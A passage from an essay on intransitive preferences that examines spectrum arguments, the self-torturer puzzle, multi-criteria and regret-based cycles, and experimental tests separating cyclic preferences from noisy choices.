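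It isn't clear that such cases are counterexamples to transitivity. *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity* explains that Temkin calls a relation nontransitive in two situations. Either it holds between A and B and between B and C but fails between A and C, or no single relation holds across all the pairs. If the standard changes from one pair to the next, "better than" may express several relations, and a loop made of several relations does not show that any one of them is intransitive. Temkin can answer that there is one standard throughout, which is what we have most reason to prefer. But he then has to explain why it is reasonable to weigh intensity and duration so differently from one comparison to another. The slight differences in intensity add up to the whole difference between agony and a hangnail, so if longer duration outweighs each of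 them, it is puzzling that it does not outweigh all of them together.

Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, suggests that the change comes from how people compare things and not from value itself. When two options are nearly the same in one respect, people often ignore it and decide on another, a shortcut known as similarity-based decision-making. They would then ignore intensity when comparing neighbouring pains but not when comparing the pains at the two ends of the sequence. Voorhoeve argues that this shortcut, together with research on how people evaluate episodes of pain, explains the cyclic preferences and gives us reason to distrust them.

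Handfield, by contrast, doubts that anyone can imagine millions of years of discomfort well enough to compare it with two years of torture. His doubt weakens the judgement about the two ends of the sequence, whereas Voorhoeve's explanation mainly weakens the judgements about neighbouring pains. Either would make the argument less convincing, though neither proves that a particular judgement is false.

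### Steps with no clear answer

Someone who gives up the premise about trade-offs does not have to say that any step makes things better, because at some steps neither pain may be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that, on one common definition, two things are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. This resembles a preferential gap, but it concerns the value of the options rather than someone's attitude to them. Handfield favours this approach. If B and C are incommensurable, for example, we cannot use the step between them to infer that A is better than Z.

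We still have to explain why every step seems to make things worse. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) discuss a similar series of populations, in which each seems better than the one before. They argue that some are only "almost better", and that this relation is not transitive. To see how this could work for pain, suppose there are 25 reasonable ways to weigh intensity against duration. Each puts a sharp break at a different step, where the drop in intensity outweighs the worsening at all the other steps. Each step then makes things worse on 24 of the 25 weighings, but Z is better than A on all of them. No single weighing produces a cycle. We get one only if we treat "worse on nearly every weighing" as "worse".

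Vagueness offers a similar explanation. In the paradox of the heap, or sorites, a series of apparently harmless steps leads to an absurd conclusion: someone with one dollar is not rich, and one more dollar never makes a person rich, so a billionaire is not rich. Most people are sure something is wrong with this argument, even though they can't say which dollar makes the difference. The spectrum argument may likewise contain a step that does not make things worse, even if there is no clear answer as to which step it is. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, accepts that the two kinds of argument differ in form, but argues that at least some spectrum arguments arise from vagueness.

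Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, agree that both replies formally block the argument but point out a drawback. If the first item is radically worse than the last, as in Temkin's version, the incommensurability or vagueness has to be radical too. We can see why from the two neighbouring pains for which no amount of the milder one is worse than a fixed amount of the other. To avoid saying that the milder pain is always at least as good, we would have to say that the comparison stays unsettled however long the milder pain lasts. It is easy to accept that ten years of the worse pain and eleven of the milder one have no settled ranking, but much harder to accept this when the milder pain lasts a billion years.

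### Nebel's defence of transitivity

Nebel argues that if we accept cycles, we lose not only a best item to choose but also the guidance to avoid bad outcomes when good ones are available. The argument uses a series of lives that combine pleasure and pain. The first life, A, has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. Each step halves the duration of the pleasure while making it slightly more intense, and doubles the duration of the pain while making it slightly milder. The last life, Z, has three years of ecstasy and more than 33 million years of very mild pain.

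By the reasoning in the original argument, each life is worse than the one before it, but Z is better than A. Someone who thinks that agony matters more than any amount of mild pain, and ecstasy more than any amount of mild pleasure, should also think that A is bad and Z is good. Nebel adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. This makes B bad, because it is worse than A, which makes C bad, and so on through Z. So anyone who accepts the cycle must either reject this principle or deny that A is bad or that Z is good. Nebel argues that denying that A is bad or that Z is good leads to the view that nothing is good or bad.

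Temkin seems to reject a similar principle for the word "hairy". He imagines adding many hairs to a head while making them slightly less evenly spread, and repeating this until there is a large bald spot. Each head seems hairier than the last, but the final one seems bald. Nebel finds it hard to believe that the extra hairs could make a head hairier without being relevant to whether it is hairy. He also points out that rejecting the principle would mean someone could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and yet not want the second. He doubts that anyone could have all three attitudes at once, let alone rationally.

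The argument does not state transitivity as a premise, but it may still depend on it. Suppose a "bad" life is one that is worse than never having existed. Nebel's principle then implies that if one life is worse than never existing, and a second life is worse than the first, the second is also worse than never existing. That is an instance of transitivity, which his opponents already reject. Nebel acknowledges that he has no decisive proof of the principle. But he shows that his opponents have to give up more than an abstract rule about rankings. They also have to deny that something worse than a bad life is bad, which most people find very hard to do.

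Nebel also uses this series to argue against some of his allies. If A is bad and B is not, it seems that B must be better than A, so the two cannot be incommensurable. So if A is bad, and B is neither better than A nor entirely incomparable with it, B must be bad too, and the chain continues as before. He tentatively prefers the explanation from vagueness.

Other philosophers disagree about how much these examples prove. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), a response to Temkin, accepts that our judgements conflict but finds only one of his examples, which involves infinity, particularly troubling. The case for keeping transitivity seems stronger, since we already have reasons to doubt some of the judgements about neighbouring pains, though its defenders still have to accept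 an odd result somewhere in Temkin's version of the series.

### The self-torturer

Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a person who seems to have cyclic preferences for ordinary reasons. She wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (unbearable). *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, discusses a version in which she receives $100,000 each time she moves up a setting and can never move back down. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so she always prefers to take the money and go one higher. But she would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $100 million.

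Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance, such as setting 25, and keep to it. The difficulty, as with other plans that require people to act against their later preferences, is that when she reaches 25 she would still rather have another $100,000 than stop. Michael Bratman replies that if she abandons her plan, she can expect to continue to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect that. If she goes on to 26, stops there, and is happy with the result, it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

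The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue instead that some of her preferences are mistaken. If she tried the settings many times in different orders and described each one, she might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. There must be such differences somewhere, because her descriptions of the first and last settings differ completely. She therefore has evidence that some settings are more painful than their neighbours, even though she can't feel the difference when she moves between them. At some point, the expected extra pain will not be worth the money.

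Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels at the moment. They also describe a smoker who faces a similar problem without any hidden differences in pain. Each cigarette has the same small chance of causing cancer, so if one is worth the risk, the next seems to be worth it too. But the smoker doesn't think a lifetime of smoking is worth the risk. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, orthodox theory allows someone with stable preferences to smoke only every cigarette or none, yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

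Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A writer who never works will not finish, but no single minute of work is necessary. So a rational writer must work often enough, but not at any particular time. Similarly, the self-torturer wants to make a good amount of money and to live relatively free of pain. She must stop at some setting that is acceptable on both counts, and any such setting will do. She can be irrational for going all the way to 1,000 even though no single increase was irrational.

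This explains why a choice can look different on its own than as part of a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, even if his pain is already as bad as the self-torturer's would be at a setting where the self-torturer should have stopped. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Barry hasn't earned millions from earlier injections, so the money may be worth more to him. But even if Barry were already rich, many people would still advise him to accept.

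*Do We Have Vague Projects?* (2016) denies that the self-torturer's goal is vague in the relevant way. It argues that an interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, so less pain is always better and there is no vague target to reach. If 1,000 increases together do more harm than $100 million is worth, then each does more harm on average than $100,000 is worth, and at least one is not worth accepting. This calculation assumes that the harms and benefits of separate steps add up, which Tenenbaum and Raffman would dispute. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that if vague projects are only more cases like the paradox of the heap, they are no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

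The self-torturer's case is weak evidence that "better than" has cycles. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but the settings can't all be equally painful, since the first is painless and the last is agony. If each increase is slight but noticeable, the case is another spectrum argument, with money in place of duration, and similar replies apply. Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the puzzle to a conflict between her attitudes to single choices and to their combined result. That conflict can arise even if every outcome has a definite place in a transitive ranking, because someone who ranks setting 1,000 far below setting 0 may still not know where to stop.

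## Can several good reasons add up to a cycle?

The self-torturer needs hundreds of settings to get into difficulty, but three options are enough for someone who cares about several things at once. Johanna Thoma's cycle concerns three flats that she could afford to rent. Edward gives the details:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | the brick wall next door | 30 minutes |
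| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |

Thoma prefers A to B because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers B to C because it is larger and has a better view, and C to A because it has a better view and a shorter commute. In each respect taken alone, her ranking is transitive:

- Size: A, B, C.
- View: B, C, A.
- Commute: C, A, B.

Thoma says the advantages in each comparison outweigh the disadvantages. But a much cruder rule, choosing whichever of two flats wins on most criteria, gives the same verdicts. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two criteria to one.

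### Criteria as voters

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in voting in the eighteenth century. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, although no voter has cyclic preferences. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the idea to a single person by counting each criterion as one vote. He argued, partly from experiments, that because utility theory requires transitivity, it cannot even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations.

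The same thing can happen with more than three options. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting among people with transitive rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise results. Two added voters can make A beat B without affecting any other pair if they agree that A is better than B and disagree about every other pair. One ranks A first and B second, followed by the other candidates. The other ranks those other candidates in reverse order, followed by A and then B. Adding two such voters for each pair of candidates produces the whole pattern. So any pattern of pairwise preferences a person has could have come from a majority vote among enough criteria, each of which ranks the options transitively.

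Jim's adviser also has three rankings of this form, but she holds a different one each day, so her choices form a cycle only when someone combines choices from different days. Thoma applies all her rankings at once, so her considered preferences form a cycle.

A group's cycle does not seem irrational to Edward, because every member is consistent and the voting rule is fair. It is less clear that the same reasoning excuses a single person's cycle. Fairness is a reason to give each voter an equal say, but it does not require Thoma to treat size, view and commute equally.

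Counting also needs at least three criteria to produce a cycle. With two, either both favour the same option or the result is a tie. Mr. S. considers only prestige and money, which rank his jobs in opposite orders, so counting cannot explain his cycle.

### When small differences don't count

In 1969 Tversky analysed rules under which a difference counts only if it is large enough. An example from Baumann shows how such a rule can lead to a cycle. Fred can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4, or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6 for lunch. He likes the more expensive meals better. Suppose he takes the cheaper of two meals if their prices differ by more than $3, and otherwise takes the one he likes better. He then prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, because the prices in each pair differ by only $2. But he prefers pizza to saltimbocca, because it saves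 him $4.

A threshold on a single scale cannot produce a cycle, as the example of Luce's coffee drinker showed. Fred's preferences form a cycle because he chooses by taste whenever the price difference is below the threshold.

Fred doesn't need a sharp threshold. Baumann lets both criteria count every time and adds up the advantages, using these numbers:

| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
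| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred's preferences are cyclic. The cycle comes from how he weighs money. The taste column adds up to zero, as it must if each meal has a fixed value for taste, because the loop ends with the same pizza it started with. The money column adds up to +0.797, even though the price changes cancel out: Fred spends $2 more, then another $2 more, then $4 less. The column doesn't add up to zero because he counts a $4 difference about 800 times as heavily as a $2 difference.

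If he gave each price a fixed value, both columns would add up to zero, so the three totals could not all be positive. More generally, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) state in *Predictably intransitive preferences* that transitivity must hold if each option has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. It also holds if people compare options attribute by attribute and weigh each difference roughly in proportion to its size.

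Baumann's Fred treats the steps from $2 to $4 and from $4 to $6 as trivial, but the two together as serious. This is different from money mattering more to him as he runs out of it. If he needed his last few dollars for the bus, he might happily go from $2 to $4 but refuse to go from $4 to $6, and he would have no cycle.

Mr. S. is like Fred. He values one step in rank more than $500, but he doesn't value two steps more than $1,000. So either he gives $1,000 more weight than two separate $500 differences combined, or he gives a two-step difference in rank less weight than two separate one-step differences combined.

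### Regret

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982 to explain some choices under uncertainty. In this theory, people value an outcome partly by comparing it with what they gave up. They feel regret if the rejected option would have turned out better, and are glad if it would have turned out worse. The theory assumes that large regrets count disproportionately more than small ones, and the measurements in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* support this.

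For example, a stallholder has to book a pitch for Saturday. Sun, cloud and rain are equally likely, and she will earn:

| Pitch | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | £300 | £200 | £100 |
| Market hall | £100 | £300 | £200 |
| Station | £200 | £100 | £300 |

In simplified form, the theory implies that she prefers one pitch to another if the average of Q(d) over the three kinds of weather is positive. Here d is how much more the first pitch earns, and Q turns that difference into a feeling that grows faster than the difference itself. Let Q be the square of the difference in hundreds of pounds, with a minus sign for a loss. If she takes the harbour over the market hall, she will be £200 better off in sun and £100 worse off in cloud or rain:

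(2² − 1² − 1²) ÷ 3 = 2/3

This is positive, so she prefers the harbour. By the same calculation, she prefers the market hall to the station because she would gain £200 in cloud, and the station to the harbour because she would gain £200 in rain.

Someone who counted the kinds of weather in which each pitch earned more would also have a cycle, but in the opposite direction. For example, the market hall earns more than the harbour in both cloud and rain. But every pitch has a one-in-three chance each of earning £100, £200 and £300, so someone who cared only about the money would be indifferent between them.

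If all three pitches are available, the stallholder gives up two whichever she books. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to choices like this and show that a person with cyclic preferences between pairs need not cycle through the options forever or lose everything to a money pump. This is weaker than showing that such a person would never pay for something they could have kept for free.

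### Can these choosers be rational?

In some situations a person does best by choosing in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna take an example from Butler and Blavatskyy (2018), in which a fund manager rewards a broker for picking whichever of the available portfolios turns out to earn more. There are three independent portfolios:

- A earns $4 million with probability 2/3, and otherwise $1 million.
- B earns $3 million for certain.
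- C earns $5 million with probability 1/3, and otherwise $2 million.

A earns more than B with probability 2/3, and B earns more than C with probability 2/3. But C earns more than A with probability 5/9, because this happens whenever C earns $5 million (1/3) and also when C earns $2 million and A earns $1 million (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). A broker who trusted transitivity and picked A over C would therefore have the smaller chance of a reward.

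The broker can still choose when all three portfolios are available. He should pick A, which has a 4/9 chance of coming first, compared with 3/9 for C and 2/9 for B. Like the princess who chooses between princes by their boxing records, he has no cycle in what he ultimately wants, because he always prefers a larger chance of the reward. The example shows that cyclic choices between pairs can serve a transitive goal, but not that it can be rational to have cyclic preferences all things considered.

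It does help to answer an objection the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1964. Tullock suggested asking someone with a cycle which of the three options they would prefer when offered all of them. He thought any answer would contradict one of their preferences between pairs. Levy's reply to Gustafsson works here too, and *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) similarly argues that two options need not rank the same way as a pair and in a larger set. For instance, the broker picks C over A when those are the only options, but picks A from all three. Baumann replies that preferences are always based on comparisons of pairs: "One option is not enough and three options are too many." This seems too strong, since the broker can easily compare three probabilities.

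Baumann defends Fred's preferences themselves. Fred knows the prices, hasn't changed his mind, and cares about two sensible things. He doesn't count price differences in proportion to their size, but Baumann sees nothing irrational in that either. Whichever lunch Fred takes, he will prefer another. Baumann argues that Fred can't avoid this and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, so he should just pick a lunch.

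Baumann still thinks that transitivity is a requirement in simpler cases. In his example, Kurt prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, and cares only about their taste. Baumann would call Kurt irrational, because nothing explains his cycle. He would say the same of anyone whose preferences cycle even though they weigh every difference on several criteria in proportion to its size. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’*, had already made a similar argument for intransitive rankings of scientific theories, which scientists also judge by several independent criteria. Veit (2024), in *Rationality and Intransitivity*, likewise holds that some violations of transitivity known from biology and the cognitive sciences are rational.

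Whichever lunch Fred chooses, he currently prefers another, but he may be able to change his preferences, which weakens the point about what he cannot do. Baumann would answer that asking Fred to change them assumes that preferences must be transitive. The critic therefore needs to point to some other drawback of Fred's cycle, and there is one in Baumann's own discussion.

Imagine that a spinner is equally likely to stop on red, white or blue, and that Fred can have one of two lunch tickets:

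| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | saltimbocca | spaghetti | pizza |
| Second | spaghetti | pizza | saltimbocca |

Whatever the colour, Fred prefers the lunch he would get with the first ticket. But both tickets give him the same chance of each lunch, at the same prices. Baumann agrees that it would be implausible to rank the first ticket higher, and concludes that we have to modify the principle of preferring the option that turns out better in every case. This is a large concession, because the principle seems at least as secure as Fred's way of counting dollars.

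Baumann also concedes that anything good is better than anything bad, so he allows rational cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. This avoids Nebel's argument, which relies on a series that runs from a bad life to a good one, but it fits awkwardly with the explanation of Fred's cycle. If every restaurant keeps raising its prices by the same amount, the differences between the meals stay the same, but each meal eventually becomes worse than going without lunch. Unless this happens to all three at once, there will be a point when some are good and others bad. Baumann must then say that a cycle among them is irrational, even though the differences that produced it haven't changed. He could reply that $2 matters more to Fred when Fred is already spending a lot, but this change would have to come at just the right price.

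### Weighing everything on one scale

Critics can say that the fault is in the rule these people use. Instead of counting criteria, Thoma could ask how much rent she would pay for each advantage. Suppose she would pay £4 a month for each square metre, £150 for the lake and £80 for the garden, and would want £3 off for each minute of commuting. The flats are then worth:

- A: £400 + £0 − £90 = £310
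- B: £280 + £150 − £180 = £250
- C: £160 + £80 − £15 = £225

She would rank them A, B, C. Different prices might give a different ranking, but never a cycle, because each flat has a single total. The rule of counting criteria put C above A because an extra 60 square metres counted as one vote, just as an extra half a square metre would have.

But Thoma may have no such prices. If she has never thought of a lake as worth a certain number of square metres, she may have made up the figure of £150 to complete the calculation. Baumann goes further and denies that any option has a value by itself. On his view, wanting something already involves a comparison, because it means preferring having it to not having it.

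If Thoma has only her three rankings to go on, a better rule is hard to find. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies here. With three or more options, no rule can give a complete and transitive ranking in every case if it meets three conditions: it follows the criteria when they all agree, it lets no single criterion always decide, and it settles each pair only by how the criteria rank that pair. Counting criteria meets all three conditions, so it must fail to give such a ranking in some cases.

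But the lack of a common scale is a better reason for a preferential gap than for a cycle. If Thoma cannot say whether 60 square metres outweigh a garden and 25 minutes, it is odd for her to firmly prefer C to A. Counting criteria doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it treats them as equally important, and the result depends on how she divides them up. Suppose she splits size into two criteria, bedroom size and living room size, and the larger flats have more of both. A then beats B by three criteria to one, and B beats C by three to one, but A and C tie at two each. The cycle disappears, although the flats and what she likes about them are the same.

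Counting may still be a sensible shortcut if weighing everything up would take more time than the choice is worth. But someone who uses it that way has a reason to think again when it leads to a cycle.

### Maurice and the description of options

Broome's traveller Maurice prefers home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and mountaineering to home because staying home would be cowardly.

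Staying at home is cowardly only if Maurice has turned down the mountains. We can therefore count it as two options, and his preferences become:

Home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down the mountains.

This ranking is transitive. It also implies that he prefers the first way of staying at home to the last, but he can never show this by choosing between them, because no choice offers both.

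But we could do the same for anyone. For Fred, we could count spaghetti instead of pizza and spaghetti instead of saltimbocca as different options. His three comparisons would then involve six options, each appearing in only one comparison. If we described everyone's options this way, no one could violate transitivity. Baumann concludes that such descriptions save transitivity only by making it trivial.

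Broome's solution is to treat two options as different only if the difference between them justifies preferring one to the other. Cowardice could justify such a preference, so Maurice can be rational. But a plate of spaghetti is no better or worse because Fred turned down pizza for it rather than veal, so his cycle remains. Thoma's does too, since flat A is the same flat whichever other flat she rejects. The stallholder is a harder case. If it is reasonable to mind regret, booking the harbour after rejecting the market hall differs from booking it after rejecting the station, and her cycle disappears, but it remains if regret over a sensible decision is foolish.

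Applying this restriction means judging which preferences are justified. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, makes this point against philosophers who follow Hume in refusing to criticise any single preference but still want preferences to be consistent with one another. Transitivity never constrains Maurice if they let him draw any distinction he likes, and if they allow only some distinctions, they are already telling him what he may reasonably care about. Allowing only some seems right, and Gustafsson did so when he denied that Mr. S. could reasonably care about having been pumped. But then nobody can tell from the form of preferences alone whether they are cyclic.

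### How a conflict becomes a cycle

Nora's conflict between her work and her father does not by itself give her cyclic preferences. Her three jobs rank Toronto, London, Leeds by quality of work, and in the reverse order by closeness to her father. If she weighs the two on one scale, she will have a transitive ranking, and if she cannot, she will have preferential gaps.

She could get a cycle by settling each pair of jobs separately, with a rule like Fred's. She could not drop in on her father after work from either Toronto or London, so she might treat them as equally far away and prefer Toronto for the work. London is only a couple of hours from Leeds by train, so she might ignore that distance and prefer London to Leeds. But she would prefer Leeds to Toronto, because an ocean between her and her father is too much to ignore. Each choice sounds reasonable if she doesn't consider the third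 job. If she compared all three together, she would see that the two differences in distance she had ignored add up to the difference between Leeds and Toronto, which she could not accept.

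## How can cyclic preferences be told apart from noisy choices?

A rule like Fred's, which ignores small differences in price, can make a person choose in a cycle. But a cycle can also come from a slip, a guess or a change of mood. Anyone looking for cyclic preferences first needs to know how many cycles such noise would produce on its own.

### How often does chance produce a cycle?

Suppose Nora tosses a fair coin to decide between each pair of three jobs. The three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes. Six match a ranking of the jobs, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. So she will choose in a cycle 25% of the time.

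More generally, let p be the probability of choosing A over B, q of choosing B over C, and r of choosing C over A. If the three choices are independent:

P(cycle) = pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

The first term is the probability of the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the second is the probability of the reverse cycle. For example, someone who ranks the options A, B, C but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time has p = q = 0.9 and r = 0.1. The formula gives 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09, so 9% of this person's patterns will be cycles, all caused by wrong answers.

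Jim's adviser makes no slips, but she ranks the meeting places differently on each of her three teaching days. If each of her three choices falls on a random day, p, q and r are all 2/3, and she produces a cycle 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3 of the time. This is the most that any mixture of transitive rankings can produce if the person draws a new ranking for each choice. (Butler and Pogrebna give the limit as 8/27, but that counts cycles in only one direction.)

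Asking the same questions many times does not remove the 25% baseline. If Nora tossed the coin 21 times for each pair, each job would still have an even chance of winning its pair, and the three majorities would still form a cycle a quarter of the time. Repetition helps because it shows how large the majorities are. If she picks one job over another 18 times out of 20, chance is very unlikely to explain the lead.

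### Looking for people who cycle

May (1954) had students choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023), his evidence was a cycle in the students' combined choices. A group can produce such a cycle even if every member has a transitive ranking, as with Condorcet's voters.

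*Transitive Mate Preferences* describes a later experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Four models that require transitive preferences all explained the choices better than four that allow intransitive ones. This is evidence that cyclic preferences are not the usual pattern, though a few participants could still have had them.

In a 1969 experiment, Tversky looked for cycles in individuals' choices among five gambles, a to e. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so e gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards printed the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to follow Fred's rule, with probability in place of price. They would ignore small differences in the chance and take the bigger prize when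 choosing between neighbouring gambles, but prefer the better chance when choosing between a and e.

Eighteen Harvard students came to a preliminary session, and he kept the eight whose choices roughly fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair. The first participant's choices were:

- a over b, 75% of the time
- b over c, 85%
- c over d, 80%
- d over e, 85%
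- e over a, 85%

Six of the eight participants had majority cycles, and by Tversky's calculation five of them departed significantly from weak stochastic transitivity. One participant explained afterwards that he had chosen the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." His account is useful evidence because the rule he described would produce the cycle without any random error.

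Tversky correctly argued that selecting participants in advance does not affect whether any one of them violates transitivity, but it does prevent us from using the eight he selected to estimate how common cycles are. The number of people who meet his selection criterion also depends on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met it with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences in probability.

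### When a person's ranking changes

A majority cycle can come from someone who, like Jim's adviser, switches between transitive rankings, so Regenwetter and colleagues look instead for choices that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce.

Bob's adviser, who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, is an example. If he ranks A above B on 90% of days and B above C on 90%, at least one of these fails on no more than 20% of days. Both hold on the other 80%, and on those days a transitive ranking must put A above C. He should therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The general condition is the triangle inequality:

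P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For Bob's adviser the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so he fails, even though he has no majority cycle.

Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60%, and A over C 40%. These choices form a majority cycle, but the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a mixture of transitive rankings can explain them. Over 15 days, the person could hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB on four days, and each of ACB, BAC and CBA on one day. A would then rank above B on nine of the 15 days (60%), B above C on nine, and C above A on nine.

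The inequality has to hold however we label the options. If it does, and the choices are forced and involve no more than five options, some mixture of transitive rankings fits the choice probabilities.

Tversky's first participant narrowly fails the test. He chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and a over e 15%, which gives 1.15. Each percentage comes from only 20 choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that luck could produce a departure this large 34% of the time. Only one of the eight participants violated the condition significantly. With 18 people in the original pool and a 5% threshold, we would expect about one such result by chance.

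Their other results are similar:

| Data | Significant violations | Expected by chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, choices pooled across people | 4 of 107 | about 5 |
| Their own 18 unselected students, three sets of lotteries each | 2 of 54 | about 3 |

In their own experiment, however, both violations came from the same student, and each would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Two violations by one student look less like chance than violations by two different students would.

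They also found that the number of cycles was a poor guide to whether choices significantly violated the condition. Five lotteries form ten groups of three, so 20 rounds of choices give 200 opportunities for a cycle. The student with the two significant violations had 29 cycles in one set of lotteries and 46 in another. But 12 of the sets of choices that did not significantly violate the condition contained more than 29 cycles.

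These findings weaken the case for widespread cyclic preferences, but the triangle inequality can both flag transitive preferences as cyclic and miss real cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who always ranks the options A, B, C, but makes mistakes 5% of the time on the first two pairs and 25% of the time on A against C. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. This person fails the test because one comparison is harder than the others, and Bob's adviser might have failed it for the same reason.

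Someone with cyclic preferences can also pass. Imagine two people who make all three choices in each session. The first ranks the options ABC, BCA or CAB in each session, each equally often. The second prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in two-thirds of sessions, and has the reverse cycle in the rest. Both choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time, but the first never produces a cycle within a session and the second always does. No test that uses only these proportions can tell them apart. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, warns that choice proportions can mislead when a person's choices are not independent.

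### Does the same cycle come back?

It therefore helps to record whole patterns of choices and see whether people repeat them. Butler and Pogrebna did this with lotteries based on the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, which the broker's three portfolios illustrate. They designed ten sets of three lotteries and a control set. A hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between every pair twice, with other tasks in between and real money at stake. In one set, each amount was equally likely:

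- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 whatever happens
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

As with the portfolios, X will probably pay more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X.

On average across the ten sets, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles. Coin tosses would produce almost exactly the same proportion, so the average alone is no evidence of cyclic preferences. But the proportion ranged from 6% in the control set to about 59% in the set above.

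The repeated patterns are much stronger evidence. In the set above, 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle in the same direction both times. We would expect about three to do so, counting both directions, if they had all tossed coins, and about nine if they had all been like Jim's adviser. Across the ten sets, students repeated all three choices in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those repeated patterns were cycles. The students who changed fewer answers between rounds also had more cycles on average (6.2 out of a possible 20, against 4.6). If carelessness caused the cycles, we would expect these students to have fewer.

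Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction from the paradox. Students tended to choose the certain £10 over X, Z over the £10, and X over Z. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cyclic preferences exist than that people choose whichever lottery will probably pay more.

Butler and Pogrebna also had the students rank all three lotteries together. If students used the same mixture of transitive rankings for both tasks, they could not put the £10 first more often than they chose it over Z, because any ranking that puts it first also puts it above Z. They put it first 48.5% of the time but chose it over Z only 35.5% of the time. A single mixture therefore cannot explain both results, although seeing a third lottery may have changed how students compared the other two.

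*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) used the two rounds to estimate how often students made mistakes. The model assumes that each student has the same true preferences in both rounds and that each pair has its own error rate. If the error rate for a pair is 10%, a student will answer differently in the two rounds 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the error rate can be estimated from how often answers change. The model can then estimate how many students truly had each pattern of preferences.

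He found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of students had them. The average across all 11 sets was 18%. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that these results generally support the original findings.

The model poorly fits the set with the most cycles. In that set, 33 students gave the common cycle in the first round and another pattern in the second, but only 13 switched the other way. Random errors should make the two numbers about equal. The ranking task between the rounds may have led some students to revise their preferences, much as Savage did when he noticed his own cycle. But the model fits the other two sets well, so the evidence does not depend on this set.

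### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to separate preferences from noise. They assume that a person's leaning on each occasion is an underlying preference plus noise that averages to zero, and that a stronger leaning produces a faster choice.

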